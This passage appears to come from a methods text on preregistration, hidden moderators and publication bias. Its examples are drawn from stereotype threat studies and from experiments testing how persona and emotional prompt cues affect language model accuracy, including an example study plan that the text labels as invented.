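Preregistration makes this kind of choice visible, as it did in a dispute about smiling. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which produces a kind of smile, than when they held it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories found no such effect in 2016, and Strack suggested that the cameras in those laboratories had suppressed it. In 2018, Noah and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment. They planned to test the interaction between the camera and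 pen position with a standard analysis, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. They instead reported a one-sided p-value of 0.051, called it marginally significant, and emphasised in the abstract that the effect was significant without a camera and absent with one.

*Musings on Preregistration*, a blog post by members of the 2016 team, argues that the plan called for simply reporting that the interaction was not significant. The bloggers were defending their own study, but anyone can check the plan and see that their argument has merit. They recommend registered reports, which make it harder to change the analysis afterwards. Their 2016 study followed a similar procedure, and they had also tested the analysis on made-up data and written down how they would interpret the results.

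A registered report also lets reviewers criticise the design while researchers can still change it. But neither preregistration nor a registered report guarantees a good design. A team could preregister a comparison of prompts with and without the sentence "You are a woman.", follow the plan perfectly, and still not know whether the word "woman" mattered or whether any added sentence would have had the same effect. Reviewers can also miss problems. The maths replication was a registered report, but most of its participants ran out of time on the test.

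Researchers often depart from their plans, too. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published preregistered studies, only 15 of which had followed their plans completely. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* examined 100 preregistered reviews of published data and found departures in every one, with a median of nine per review. Most were undisclosed. Peer reviewers seldom catch departures, because comparing a plan with a paper takes a lot of work. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Their tool finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper and uses a language model to judge whether they agree.

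It is unclear how much preregistration has improved psychology so far. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to read a study's plan instead of trusting the study just because it was preregistered.

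Preregistration has been rare in laboratory research on stereotype threat. For her thesis at the University of Lethbridge, Booth examined 50 papers from 2001 to 2023 that reported laboratory experiments on women's maths performance. An assistant removed dates and citations so that she couldn't tell how old each paper was. Sample and group sizes grew over the period, and open data became more common, but she found no clear improvement in her other measures of methods and reporting. Only 14 papers gave the exact wording of the threat, one shared its full maths test, and one was preregistered. Fifty papers are too few to rule out gradual progress. Booth also left out online and classroom studies, so her review doesn't cover Finnigan's survey or the registered report from Dutch classrooms.

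### A preregistration for a cue study

A useful plan is specific enough that another team could run the study from it. The table shows an example plan for testing the claim about "You are a woman." The models, dates and pilot results in it are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | "You are a woman." lowers accuracy on secondary school maths questions by at least 2 points, averaged over three models, compared with "You are a person." |
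| Pilot | In January 2027, the team tried four wordings on 300 questions with Model A. None of those questions is in the main study. |
| Models and dates | Models A, B and C, each under its provider's exact version name. All answers date from 1 to 14 February 2027. |
| Settings | Default temperature, medium reasoning, a limit of 8,000 tokens, no tools and no memory. Each question starts a new conversation, and the prompts run in random order. |
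| System prompts | No added sentence; "You are a person."; "You are a woman."; "You are a man."; "You are a cyclist." |
| User message | "Solve the problem. Write only your final answer on the last line.", followed by the question. |
| Prompt known to lower scores | "You are a person.", with an irrelevant sentence in a random third of the questions. The sentences lowered accuracy by about 9 points in the pilot, so the expected overall fall is 3 points. |
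| Items | 2,000 questions, drawn at random from a named public collection and listed in an attached file. |
| Scoring | A program reads the last line and accepts equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Two people who can't see the system prompt mark any answer the program can't read. Refusals and blank answers count as wrong. |
| Answers that reach the limit | One more attempt with 16,000 tokens. If that fails too, the answer counts as wrong. |
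| Exclusions | Only questions whose official answer two people judge to be wrong before anyone sees the scores. These drop out for every model and prompt. |
| Main test | For each question, the score with "woman" minus the score with "person", averaged over the three models. The result is the mean of these differences with a 95% interval, and there is no adjustment for anything else. |
| Other tests | "Woman" against "man", "woman" against "cyclist", and the main comparison in each model separately. Holm's method covers these five tests. |
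| Stopping rule | One run per question, prompt and model. Nobody compares the prompts' scores until every run is complete. |

The stopping rule matters because each look at the results is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. If the team tested the difference after each fifth of the questions and stopped as soon as it was significant, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to about 14%.

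The plan also links each possible result to a conclusion:

| 95% interval for the accuracy difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below −2 points | The evidence supports the claim for these models and this wording. |
| Includes −2 points | The claim is undecided, even if the fall is significant. |
| Entirely above −2 points, and the prompt known to lower scores did so significantly | The claim fails. If the interval is also entirely below zero, the team reports a smaller fall. |
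| Entirely above −2 points, but the prompt known to lower scores had no significant effect | The claim is undecided, because the study may be unable to detect a fall. |

With 2,000 questions, the interval should extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate. If the cue does nothing, the main comparison will probably count against the claim. But the true fall has to be about 4 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim, because the whole interval must lie below −2. It is better to work this out while writing the plan, before paying for 36,000 answers.

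Some recent AI studies have gone further. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, set out in advance how its abstract would describe the different possible results. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies of a language model. The plan for the fourth stated that any recorded departure would make every claim "descriptive only", and the researchers applied this rule to their results. Such a strict rule stops researchers from arguing afterwards that a departure was harmless, but it can also make them give up their main conclusion over a trivial slip. In most cases, listing every departure and reporting the result with and without it is enough.

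### Running the experiment privately first

Preregistering an experiment on people is meaningful partly because secretly running it beforehand would be expensive. But a team studying a language model can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that works, and then preregister it. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistration.

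Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that the low cost of these experiments makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can so easily search for a result. Her example is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She tested it in 2,430 ways by combining nine models with different system prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers. Depending on the combination, the models' estimates moved away from the number, were unaffected by it, or moved towards it more strongly than people's usually do. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since the most extreme of 2,430 results will always look dramatic. But a researcher who reported only a few of these results could support almost any conclusion.

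Her proposed template asks researchers to declare their pilots, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Pilots are fine, but readers need to know about them. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a cue that has no effect on accuracy, each on a different set of 200 questions, and 20% of answers change. The worst wording will appear to lower accuracy by about 6 points on average. If the team runs that wording on new questions, the expected fall is zero.

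Researchers can lie about their pilots, so confirming the result on new material gives better protection. The new material should match the breadth of the claim. New questions guard against luck with the first set, provided the team hasn't used them before. A claim about female personas in general also requires wordings not used in the pilot, and a claim about language models in general requires additional models.

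Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Probably nobody outside the company that makes that model will have tried the experiment on it. The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models read two days of a person's food diary and were asked which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the later day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 100 pairs of days, and counted a false finding whenever a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 false findings, 32 (73%) disappeared with the next model. In the other task, identifying peer reviews written by AI, 17 of 23 disappeared. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

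These figures are less impressive than they look, at least for the diaries. With 100 pairs, a model that favoured neither day would reach 53% by chance between a fifth and a third of the time. Most of the false findings would therefore probably have disappeared if the researchers had tested the *same* model on 100 new pairs. The study is good evidence for confirming a result on fresh material, but it doesn't show that a new model is necessary. Testing a new model can also mislead, because a cue that really affects today's models may not affect the next one. It therefore suits claims about language models in general better than claims about named models.

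### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration is still voluntary and uncommon in machine learning. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), by van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, proposed questions that preregistration plans in language research should answer and argued for registered reports. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but *Reproducibility* (2025) describes them as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences. In 2026, a long-running challenge to reproduce published results became an official NeurIPS track, according to the conference's *MLRC 2026*. The track makes repeat tests more prominent but doesn't commit the original researchers to a plan.

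The *Call for Registrations* for ICSME 2026, a software maintenance conference, invites researchers to submit their methods and planned analyses for review before they run the study. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents.

For now, individual teams have to invent their own procedures, which can fail. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the team put each plan in a public, dated file before the pilot. They also wrote a program to help enforce the procedure, but later found no evidence that the program had ever run.

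## When an effect appears only under some conditions

Even if researchers follow a preregistered plan exactly and find no effect, a defender of the claim can object that the study lacked a condition the effect needs. Murphy raises this objection to the failed replications of stereotype threat. The same objection is easy to raise with language models, because a cue with no average effect usually seems to affect some model on some task.

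### Murphy's three conditions

Murphy writes that stereotype threat lowers test scores only when three conditions are met. The test-taker must be worried about being judged through a stereotype. The stakes must be high, either for her future, as in a college entrance exam, or for her identity, because she doesn't want people to think her group is dumb. And the test must be hard enough to push her to the limit of her ability. Murphy thinks that many studies didn't make sure these conditions were met, and that a failed replication should prompt further inquiry.

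Some real effects appear only under certain conditions. Milk upsets the stomachs of people who can't digest lactose, but a trial in which nearly everyone can digest it would find almost no effect. An average can also hide a large effect in a small group. In the maths replication, the 95% interval for the effect on women reached down to −0.15. If only a quarter of the women met Murphy's conditions, a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in that quarter would still fit the data. At least one of the conditions defenders cite also predates the failed replications, since Steele and Aronson suspected in 1995 that the test had to be frustratingly hard. Gollwitzer and Schwabe (2021), in *Context Dependency as a Predictor of Replicability*, argue that parts of psychology neglect context, and that context may explain why many effects don't replicate.

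Nobody has said how hard or how high-stakes a test must be. In a University of Vienna master's thesis, *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women*, Schreier (2025) points out that Steele asked in 1997 for a test of moderate difficulty, arguing that a very hard test reveals as little about ability as a very easy one. Murphy, however, asks for a really hard test. A defender can therefore dismiss a null result on a moderate test by saying the test was too easy, or on a very hard test by saying it was too hard.

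Murphy's objection about difficulty has some merit. The Dutch pupils and the students in the maths replication correctly answered most of the questions they reached, whereas only about 30% of earlier test-takers had solved the problems in Steele and Aronson's first study. But anyone who thinks this explains the null results could set a limit, for example that the effect appears only when the comparison group scores below 40%. The next null result on a test that hard would then count against the theory.

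The stakes are a bigger problem for the defence. Most of the experiments that found an effect had no consequences for anyone's future, so the participants' identity must have been what was at stake. A replication that gives the same instructions then has the same stakes. Defenders have also dismissed null results from real exams, arguing that a real exam threatens everyone in the group. If we accept both objections, a null result can't count against the theory whether the stakes are low or high. *Unjustified generalization*, a commentary on ideology in social psychology, suggests that researchers think less about the differences between the laboratory and real life when they like an explanation, and offers stereotype threat as a possible example.

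Defenders also inspect failures more closely than successes. A reader who commented on Inzlicht's essay noted that Steele and Aronson never measured how much their participants cared about the subject, although this is a key condition in the theory. Stanford students probably did care, but if we can assume that in a study that found an effect, we should also assume it about similar students in a study that didn't.

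### Two replications with Asian women

In 1999, Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady studied Asian American women, who are stereotyped as good at maths because they are Asian and bad at it because they are women. Before a maths test, 46 women answered questions about their family and ethnicity, about mixed or single-sex housing, or about neutral topics. Those reminded of being Asian did best, and those reminded of being women did worst. A second study, with 19 women in Canada, found no significant effect. Shih and colleagues suggested that these women, who were recent immigrants, might not have known the stereotypes.

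That explanation was sensible, though it came after a null result. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014) took it into account in a preregistered study, *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*. They planned to recruit only women who knew both stereotypes. When they couldn't find enough, they recruited Asian women at six universities in the south-eastern United States whether or not they knew the stereotypes, and asked most of them about the stereotypes after the test. They analysed the results for everyone first, then for only those who knew both.

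Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, followed the same protocol at Berkeley but improved it by asking about the stereotypes online before the laboratory session, so neither the reminder nor the test could affect the answers. The table compares women reminded of their gender with women reminded of being Asian. A negative d means the women reminded of their gender correctly answered a smaller share of the questions they attempted.

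| | Gibson and colleagues | Moon and Roeder |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the study | 158 | 139 |
| Effect size d, all women | −0.27 (−0.65 to 0.11) | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.25) |
| Women who knew both stereotypes | 127 | 106 |
| Effect size d, those women only | −0.53 (−0.97 to −0.09) | −0.27 (−0.75 to 0.22) |

In the first study, the effect was significant only among women who knew the stereotypes. This doesn't show that knowing them matters, because a significant result in one analysis and a nonsignificant one in another don't establish a difference. Researchers would need to compare the effect in women who knew the stereotypes with the effect in women who didn't, and Gibson and colleagues don't report this comparison.

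By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 23 women in the two reminder groups didn't know both stereotypes. For the overall effect to be as small as −0.27, those of the 23 who were reminded of their gender must have outscored the others by around 0.6 standard deviations. The theory predicts no effect in such women. If they had shown none, the overall difference would have been about −0.4, and significant without excluding anybody. Much of the apparent importance of knowing the stereotypes therefore comes from a few women whose results the theory doesn't explain.

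The timing of the questions is another weakness, as Gibson and colleagues acknowledge. If the reminder or the test changed what women said they knew, the women left in each group were no longer comparable. The study also provides little evidence that the gender reminder lowered scores. Among women who knew the stereotypes, those reminded of their gender scored 0.17 standard deviations below those who answered neutral questions, a difference well within what chance could produce. Most of the gap between the two reminder groups came from higher scores after the Asian reminder.

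Moon and Roeder found no significant effect in either analysis, and the women who answered neutral questions did best. Identification with maths, another proposed moderator, made no detectable difference in either study. Women scored lower on Moon and Roeder's test than on the other study's, with averages between 43% and 50%, so Murphy's difficulty condition doesn't obviously explain the null result.

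Still, the second study is a weak refutation. It fell short of its recruitment target of 156 women. If the true effect among women who knew the stereotypes were −0.53, a study with these group sizes would detect it only a little more than half the time. Combining the two estimates for those women gives about −0.41, with an interval from −0.74 to −0.09. The effect may therefore appear only among women who know the stereotypes, but this has not been confirmed, and the combined estimate depends heavily on the study in which participants were asked the question too late.

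Mitchell (2014) described the first replication as a success and the second as a failure, and argued that such "oscillations" should give pause to people who put their faith in replications. He noted that the second study's confidence interval excluded the original effect, but so did the interval for the first study's full sample. The original contrast explained 7% of the variation in scores, and the intervals' upper limits were 6% and 5%. The two replications also had similar results. Their overall effects differ by 0.10, and two samples of this size from the same population would differ by at least that much about 73% of the time. FORRT's *Stereotype Susceptibility*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, more accurately records the first result as mixed.

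### Comparing studies that met the conditions with studies that didn't

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, so it can compare those that met a condition with those that did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody assigned the conditions to studies at random. Studies with harder tests, for example, may also have had smaller samples or older materials.

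Picho-Kiroga, Turnbull and Rodrigueze-Leahy published a meta-analysis of this kind in 2021, on women's performance in maths. They argued that researchers had misspecified the theory by leaving out conditions it names. According to Warne's summary in *No Strong Evidence of Stereotype Threat in Females* (2022), they found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations (−0.28 with the sign used here). They considered even this an overestimate, because most of the studies had features that inflate the effect.

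That finding is a problem for the hidden-conditions defence. If a condition is necessary, a study that leaves it out should find a smaller effect or none. So if leaving out conditions was one of the features that inflated the effect, the published results are the opposite of what Murphy's argument predicts.

Readers also reported several errors in the raw data, and the researchers then revised the article. *Corrigendum to Stereotype Threat and Its Problems* (2022) lists changes to the flow diagram of excluded studies, the description of the power calculation and a table of results. Warne argued that fundamental errors undermined the meta-analysis and that the data, even if sound, best fitted a true effect of zero. But if the data are as flawed as he says, they are a poor basis for any estimate, including zero. He concluded that there is no compelling evidence that stereotype threat is real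 in females. The large preregistered studies of maths scores support his conclusion about performance, but not about whether women feel the threat.

Schreier's later and larger analysis covered 92 studies with 11,608 women and found an average effect of −0.18. She drew six conditions from the theory's early papers:

- The stereotype is relevant to the task.
- The person identifies with the stereotyped group.
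- The person knows the stereotype.
- The person cares about the subject.
- The stereotype threatens how the person sees herself or how others see her.
- The task is difficult enough.

She treated the first three as satisfied in every study, because all the experiments made gender salient in a science or maths setting and most women know the stereotype. She then tested whether the other three explained why some studies found larger effects than others. They explained little of the variation. Most of the variation was between results within the same study, so differences between studies, such as the country or the kind of student, can't have caused it.

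The average is also a poor guide to what another study would find. Schreier's *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, was wide. She also repeated the analysis with many combinations of defensible choices about which studies to include and how to analyse them, and nearly half of the combinations gave no significant average effect.

This is evidence that the conditions don't matter, but it isn't decisive. Schreier found that researchers had defined and measured the conditions inconsistently, and a badly measured condition can look unimportant when it isn't. Her analysis also can't test Murphy's suggestion that participants in some samples didn't care enough about their group identity, because she assumed that all the women identified with their group.

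*The uniformity of stereotype threat* avoids some of these problems by using raw data from 31 experiments, with 3,357 people from stereotyped groups. A test is harder for students with lower earlier scores, so if difficulty matters, stereotype threat should hurt them more. The preregistered analysis found evidence that the effect did not vary with earlier scores. However, the theory also predicts a larger effect on people who identify strongly with the subject, who tend to have higher earlier scores. The two conditions could partly cancel out, so a study that varies difficulty directly would be a better test of either condition.

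### How much results vary between laboratories

If hidden conditions often decide whether an effect appears, the same experiment should give different results in different places. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) checked this in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, using 68 sets of results from 13 preregistered projects in which many laboratories ran the same procedures. One project tested whether people score differently on a trivia quiz after thinking about a professor rather than a football hooligan.

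*Heterogeneity* is variation in the true effect from one study to another. Observed effects vary even if the true effect is the same everywhere, because each laboratory tests different people. A common measure, I², estimates the share of the observed variation that chance doesn't explain. In 48 of the 68 sets (71%), the heterogeneity was not significant. The projects would usually have detected medium or large heterogeneity, but on average they had only a 43% chance of detecting small heterogeneity.

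So changing the location and the participants usually made little difference, though not always. By chance alone, about 3 of the 68 sets would show significant heterogeneity, but 20 did. Some statisticians argue that finding any heterogeneity under such uniform conditions implies much more of it elsewhere. Goldberg and van der Linden likewise argue in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications* that the variation in one of these projects matters for explaining failed replications.

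Olsson-Collentine and colleagues also found that effects with an average near zero varied least. One reason is that questionnaires of differing accuracy shrink a true correlation by different amounts but leave a correlation of zero unchanged. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5, an accurate pair of questionnaires might show 0.40 and a less accurate pair 0.30. An average near zero could also come from positive and negative effects cancelling out. Murphy's theory allows this, since she expects threat to raise scores on easy tests. But results would then differ between laboratories by more than chance predicts. The maths replication showed no sign of this, although eight or nine laboratories are too few to rule out modest differences.

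These projects can't test every hidden condition. The laboratories in each project used the same materials, so if a maths test was too easy, it was too easy in every laboratory. The results are evidence against the explanation that a replication failed because it took place in another city with other students, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a different test would have shown the effect.

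### When a cue works on some models and not others

In studies of language models, a cue rarely has the same effect on every model and benchmark. In the Igbo study, personas raised one model's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered another's by five or six. Those differences are too large to be chance. Many published differences are smaller, and a researcher who tests ten models on ten benchmarks has a hundred combinations in which a small difference could appear by chance.

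*Moderator hunting* is searching the data, after a null result, for a condition under which the effect appears. Even if a cue does nothing, a researcher who checks 20 independent subgroups, such as small models, hard questions or prompts in French, has about a 40% chance of finding a significant fall in performance in at least one. Whichever subgroup shows the fall, it is easy to find an explanation afterwards, such as that small models are easily distracted or that large models have learned the stereotype better.

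Researchers can test whether such a pattern is real by learning it from one set of data and using it to predict another. In September 2026, Zhou, Liu and colleagues did this with seven openly available model families in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*. They studied the models' choices rather than their accuracy, using two-option questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements that had no correct answer.

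The researchers changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the *log odds* of choosing option A. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the model chose A 50% of the time with a cautious persona and 73% of the time with a bold one, the log odds would rise from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. They measured 57 attributes this way, first in each model's base version and then in a version trained further, for example to follow instructions.

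The researchers wanted to know whether the training changed all the effects in proportion. If risk tolerance had an effect of 0.5 before the training and 1.0 after it, its multiplier would be 2. In one simple account, every attribute in a model has the same multiplier, while a more detailed account allows a different multiplier for each attribute and type of question. A single multiplier can't describe OLMo-3, for example, because training strengthened most of its effects but weakened those of gender.

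Adding multipliers never worsens the fit to the original data, so the researchers estimated them on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They then tried the same multipliers in other settings, after adjusting their overall strength.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the questions | Separate multipliers predicted better than a single one in six of seven models, significantly in two. |
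| The model | Multipliers borrowed from another model predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, significantly in 29. |
| The wording of the prompt | Learning new multipliers worked significantly better than reusing the old ones in all six models tested. |
| Only the examples in the prompt | Reusing the old multipliers beat a single multiplier in four of six models. |

Zhou and colleagues call the effects "predictable without being portable". A pattern that predicted a model's answers to new questions often stopped predicting them when the model or wording changed. A second adjustment to the borrowed multipliers removed the significant losses between models but brought no significant benefit.

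The predictable part was modest even in OLMo-3, which had the clearest pattern. Separate multipliers reduced the typical prediction error there only from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. Context also mattered in the base models, where a single trait had only 2% to 10% as large an effect within a full description of a person as it had alone.

The study used fairly small models (seven to nine billion parameters), so its results may not hold for larger ones. It also doesn't show that effects on accuracy behave in the same way. When a question has a correct answer, a persona might have a more limited effect on the model, or the effect might depend even more on how well the model knows the subject. But the same method can be applied directly to accuracy. A researcher who thinks a cue hurts small models on hard questions can use the first set of results to predict the drop in accuracy on new questions,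 in new small models and with new wordings, and then check each prediction separately.

### A rule for accepting a moderator

Researchers should accept a moderator only if they named it beforehand, tested it as an interaction and confirmed it on fresh data.

Naming a condition means describing it precisely enough that another team could check whether a study meets it. "Models with fewer than ten billion parameters" is specific enough, but "weaker models" isn't. Flore and colleagues did this for the four moderators in their study of Dutch classrooms. A condition proposed only after a null result is still a legitimate hypothesis for the next study, but it can't be used to explain away that result.

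The interaction test is necessary because testing each model separately can mislead. Suppose a cue lowers Model A's accuracy by 3 points, with an interval for the change from −5.6 to −0.4, and Model B's by 1.5 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 1.1. Only Model A's fall is statistically significant. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference between the changes (A minus B) is −1.5 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 2.2, so the data don't show that the cue affects the models differently. Testing whether it does may take several times as many items as measuring the fall in one model.

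Where possible, researchers should also assign the condition at random. To test Murphy's view of difficulty, they could give some students a hard version of a test and others a moderate one, and present the cue to only some students in each group. They could use the questionnaire she helped to develop to measure worry about being judged, though they would have to place it carefully, since asking about stereotypes before a test is itself a cue. If the cue lowered scores only on the hard version, that would be evidence for the defence, because the experiment could also have produced evidence against it.

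If the researcher who searched 20 subgroups has to find the fall again in new data from the same subgroup, her chance of being misled by the search drops from 40% to about 1%. To support a claim about small models in general, the new data must come from small models that weren't in the original search. If the fall doesn't appear in the new data, she should report the average effect and describe the subgroup result as unconfirmed.

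## Reading a published literature that may be selective

If a researcher searches 20 subgroups and reports all 20, readers can judge the one that stood out, but if she reports only that one, they can't allow for the search. The same problem arises when journals publish only the studies that found an effect, so someone who reads every published paper carefully can still reach the wrong conclusion.

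### How selection creates an effect

Suppose many laboratories test a cue that has no effect, each with 22 people who get the cue and 22 who don't. Their estimates of d will scatter around zero, and about one in 40 will show a statistically significant fall in scores. Only large estimates reach significance in studies this small, so these falls will average about d = −0.7. If journals publish only the significant falls, the literature will show a large effect, and the studies will seem to confirm one another.

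That is almost the same as the −0.73 average calculated earlier for a true effect of −0.2, so the average of significant results from such studies is nearly useless for estimating the true effect.

Selection this strict is hard to believe, because there would have to be about 390 unpublished studies for every ten published. But researchers who can choose among several analyses get false positives more often than one time in 40, so the number of unpublished studies could be smaller. Selection could also be partial. If journals also published one in 20 of the other results, the average published effect would still be about −0.23, although only a third of the published results would be significant.

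Larger studies exaggerate less. The table shows what happens when the true effect is zero and only significant falls appear.

| People per group | Standard error of d | Weakest significant estimate | Average published d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.30 | −0.59 | −0.70 |
| 50 | 0.20 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 0.14 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

### Looking for missing studies

Most tests for publication bias look for the pattern in this table, where less precise studies find larger effects. A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with effect on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, and puts the most precise studies at the top. If every study estimates the same effect and none is missing, the points form a symmetrical funnel that widens towards the bottom. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty.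 With only a dozen or so points, an apparent gap can easily be due to chance.

*Egger's test* fits a line that predicts each study's effect from its standard error, giving precise studies more weight, and tests whether the line slopes. A significant slope means that small studies found different effects from large ones, which statisticians call a *small-study effect*. The test often misses a real slope when there are few studies. Its basic form also assumes that the results are independent, but many papers contribute several results from the same people.

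Researchers can also use the line to correct the average. They extend it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study, and read off the effect. For the studies in the table this gives zero, the right answer. But the method can overcorrect when there is a real effect. Suppose the true effect is −0.5 and the literature contains equal numbers of significant studies with 22, 50 and 100 people per group. The line then gives only −0.27. A common variant uses the squared standard error and gets closer, at −0.44. But for studies of the same three sizes with no true effect, it gives −0.23. Researchers therefore can't know which version to trust unless they already know roughly what the true effect is.

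*Selection models* estimate the average effect together with how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published, relative to a significant one. Suppose ten of the 40 experiments in a literature, each with 22 people per group, found a significant fall. Two explanations fit that count equally well. The true effect could be about −0.39 with every result published, or it could be zero with only about 8% of the other results published. The average of the 30 nonsignificant results can help separate these explanations, because it should be about −0.26 under the first and about zero under the second.

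Correcting for selective publication depends on a model that describes the selection correctly. A simple model assumes that publication depends on whether a result passes the 5% significance threshold, and that true effects follow a bell curve across studies. Its estimates can be wrong if researchers changed their analysis until a result became significant, instead of leaving the study unpublished. In stereotype threat research, journals may also have selected papers for a significant interaction between gender and stereotype threat, while most meta-analyses examine the effect on women alone. A model that uses only the women's results could then miss much of the selection.

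### What the tests found for stereotype threat

*Does Stereotype Threat Affect Test Performance of Minorities and Women?* (Nguyen and Ryan, 2008) is the most prominent early meta-analysis. It found an average effect of −0.26, and the effect differed between stereotypes about race and those about gender.

Zigerell (2017), in *Potential Publication Bias in the Stereotype Threat Literature*, reanalysed the 2008 data and found a small-study effect. He then applied four corrections, with results ranging from essentially no change, through a cut of half (to about −0.13), to an effect near zero. He concluded that researchers should be equally cautious about citing the meta-analysis as evidence of a meaningful effect and citing his corrections as evidence of a negligible one. The journal also published a reply, Ryan and Nguyen (2017), *Publication bias and stereotype threat research*. More reanalysis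 of the same studies is unlikely to settle the question, because each correction relies on an assumption about the missing results that researchers can't fully check using the published ones.

In *Does stereotype threat influence performance of girls in stereotyped domains?*, Flore and Wicherts (2015) combined 47 comparisons of schoolgirls and found an average effect of −0.22. None of their moderators was significant, and several tests showed signs of publication bias, which they warned might seriously distort this literature. They proposed a large replication to get a less biased estimate, and the Dutch classroom study was that replication. Because it was a registered report, its estimate of −0.05 is a better check on the meta-analysis than any statistical correction. We would expect selective publication to produce this difference, although Dutch classrooms may also differ from the settings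 of the earlier studies.

Methods for detecting selective reporting still disagree. In Schreier's meta-analysis, less precise studies contributed disproportionately to the average effect of −0.18. Older studies also found larger effects than recent ones, some of which found that women did better under threat. But her selection model showed no evidence of selective reporting. Schreier judged the effect trivial after accounting for the signs of bias. She may be right, but the selection model's result is a reason not to treat those signs as proof.

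### Why small studies can find larger effects honestly

Small-study effects can arise without publication bias. For example, some researchers might test 25 women per group in a laboratory, choosing women who care about maths and giving them a very hard test. Others might hand out a one-page message in classrooms, with 200 girls per group. If the true effects are −0.4 in the laboratory and −0.1 in the classroom, the funnel plot will be lopsided even if every study is published. Zigerell mentions this possibility when he says that unexplored moderators could explain his result.

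Small studies can also show larger effects because of how researchers plan them. A team that expects a large effect needs fewer people, so if its expectation is correct, small studies will tend to be those with large effects. Effects would also shrink as samples grew if the early studies were smaller and the stereotype has since weakened, as Murphy argues.

Repeating a small study's procedure with many more people is the best way to separate these explanations. The replication of the 2005 experiment on women and maths did this, and the estimate went from −0.82 to −0.006. A difference between laboratories and classrooms can't explain that change, though the new maths questions or a weaker stereotype might explain some of it.

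When nobody has run such a replication, readers can ask whether a paper's success rate is plausible. Ulrich Schimmack did this on his blog, Replication Index, for Steele and Aronson's three experiments on test scores. The key comparisons between groups of Black students had p-values of 0.005, 0.023 and 0.020. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, the three tests would have power of about 81%, 62% and 64%, and all three would be significant about a third of the time. That rate is not suspicious on its own, but observed power is usually too high when only significant results are reported, so the real chance may have been much lower. Schimmack also notes that the three results are unusually similar in strength, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Three results are too few to show that any others are missing. His more modest conclusion, that the paper is weak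 support for strong claims, is easier to defend.

### The best of eleven phrases

Research on prompts has a well-known example of selection inside a single paper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 additions to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and tested them on 45 tasks with six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. The abstract reports a relative improvement of 8.00% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

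On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert. The table shows the average scores of the six models with prompts written by people and with prompts written by a language model.

| Prompts written by | No added phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
| A language model | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

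The headline BIG-Bench gain of 115% matches the average of 17% and 213%, the two gains from the best phrase. Vaugrante and colleagues, whose own test found a change of about 1 point, criticised relying on the best phrase. When they averaged across the phrases instead, they got a gain of 4.42%, or less than half a point on the scale.

Their figure covers only the prompts written by people. With the machine-written prompts, the average phrase still more than doubled the score, so choosing the best phrase can't fully explain the gain. The very low starting score also explains part of it. Without an emotional phrase, GPT-4 scored 6.70 with the machine-written prompts and 22.69 with the human ones, so the phrases may have partly made up for bad prompts. Even with the best phrase, the machine-written prompts did worse than human prompts with no emotional phrase.

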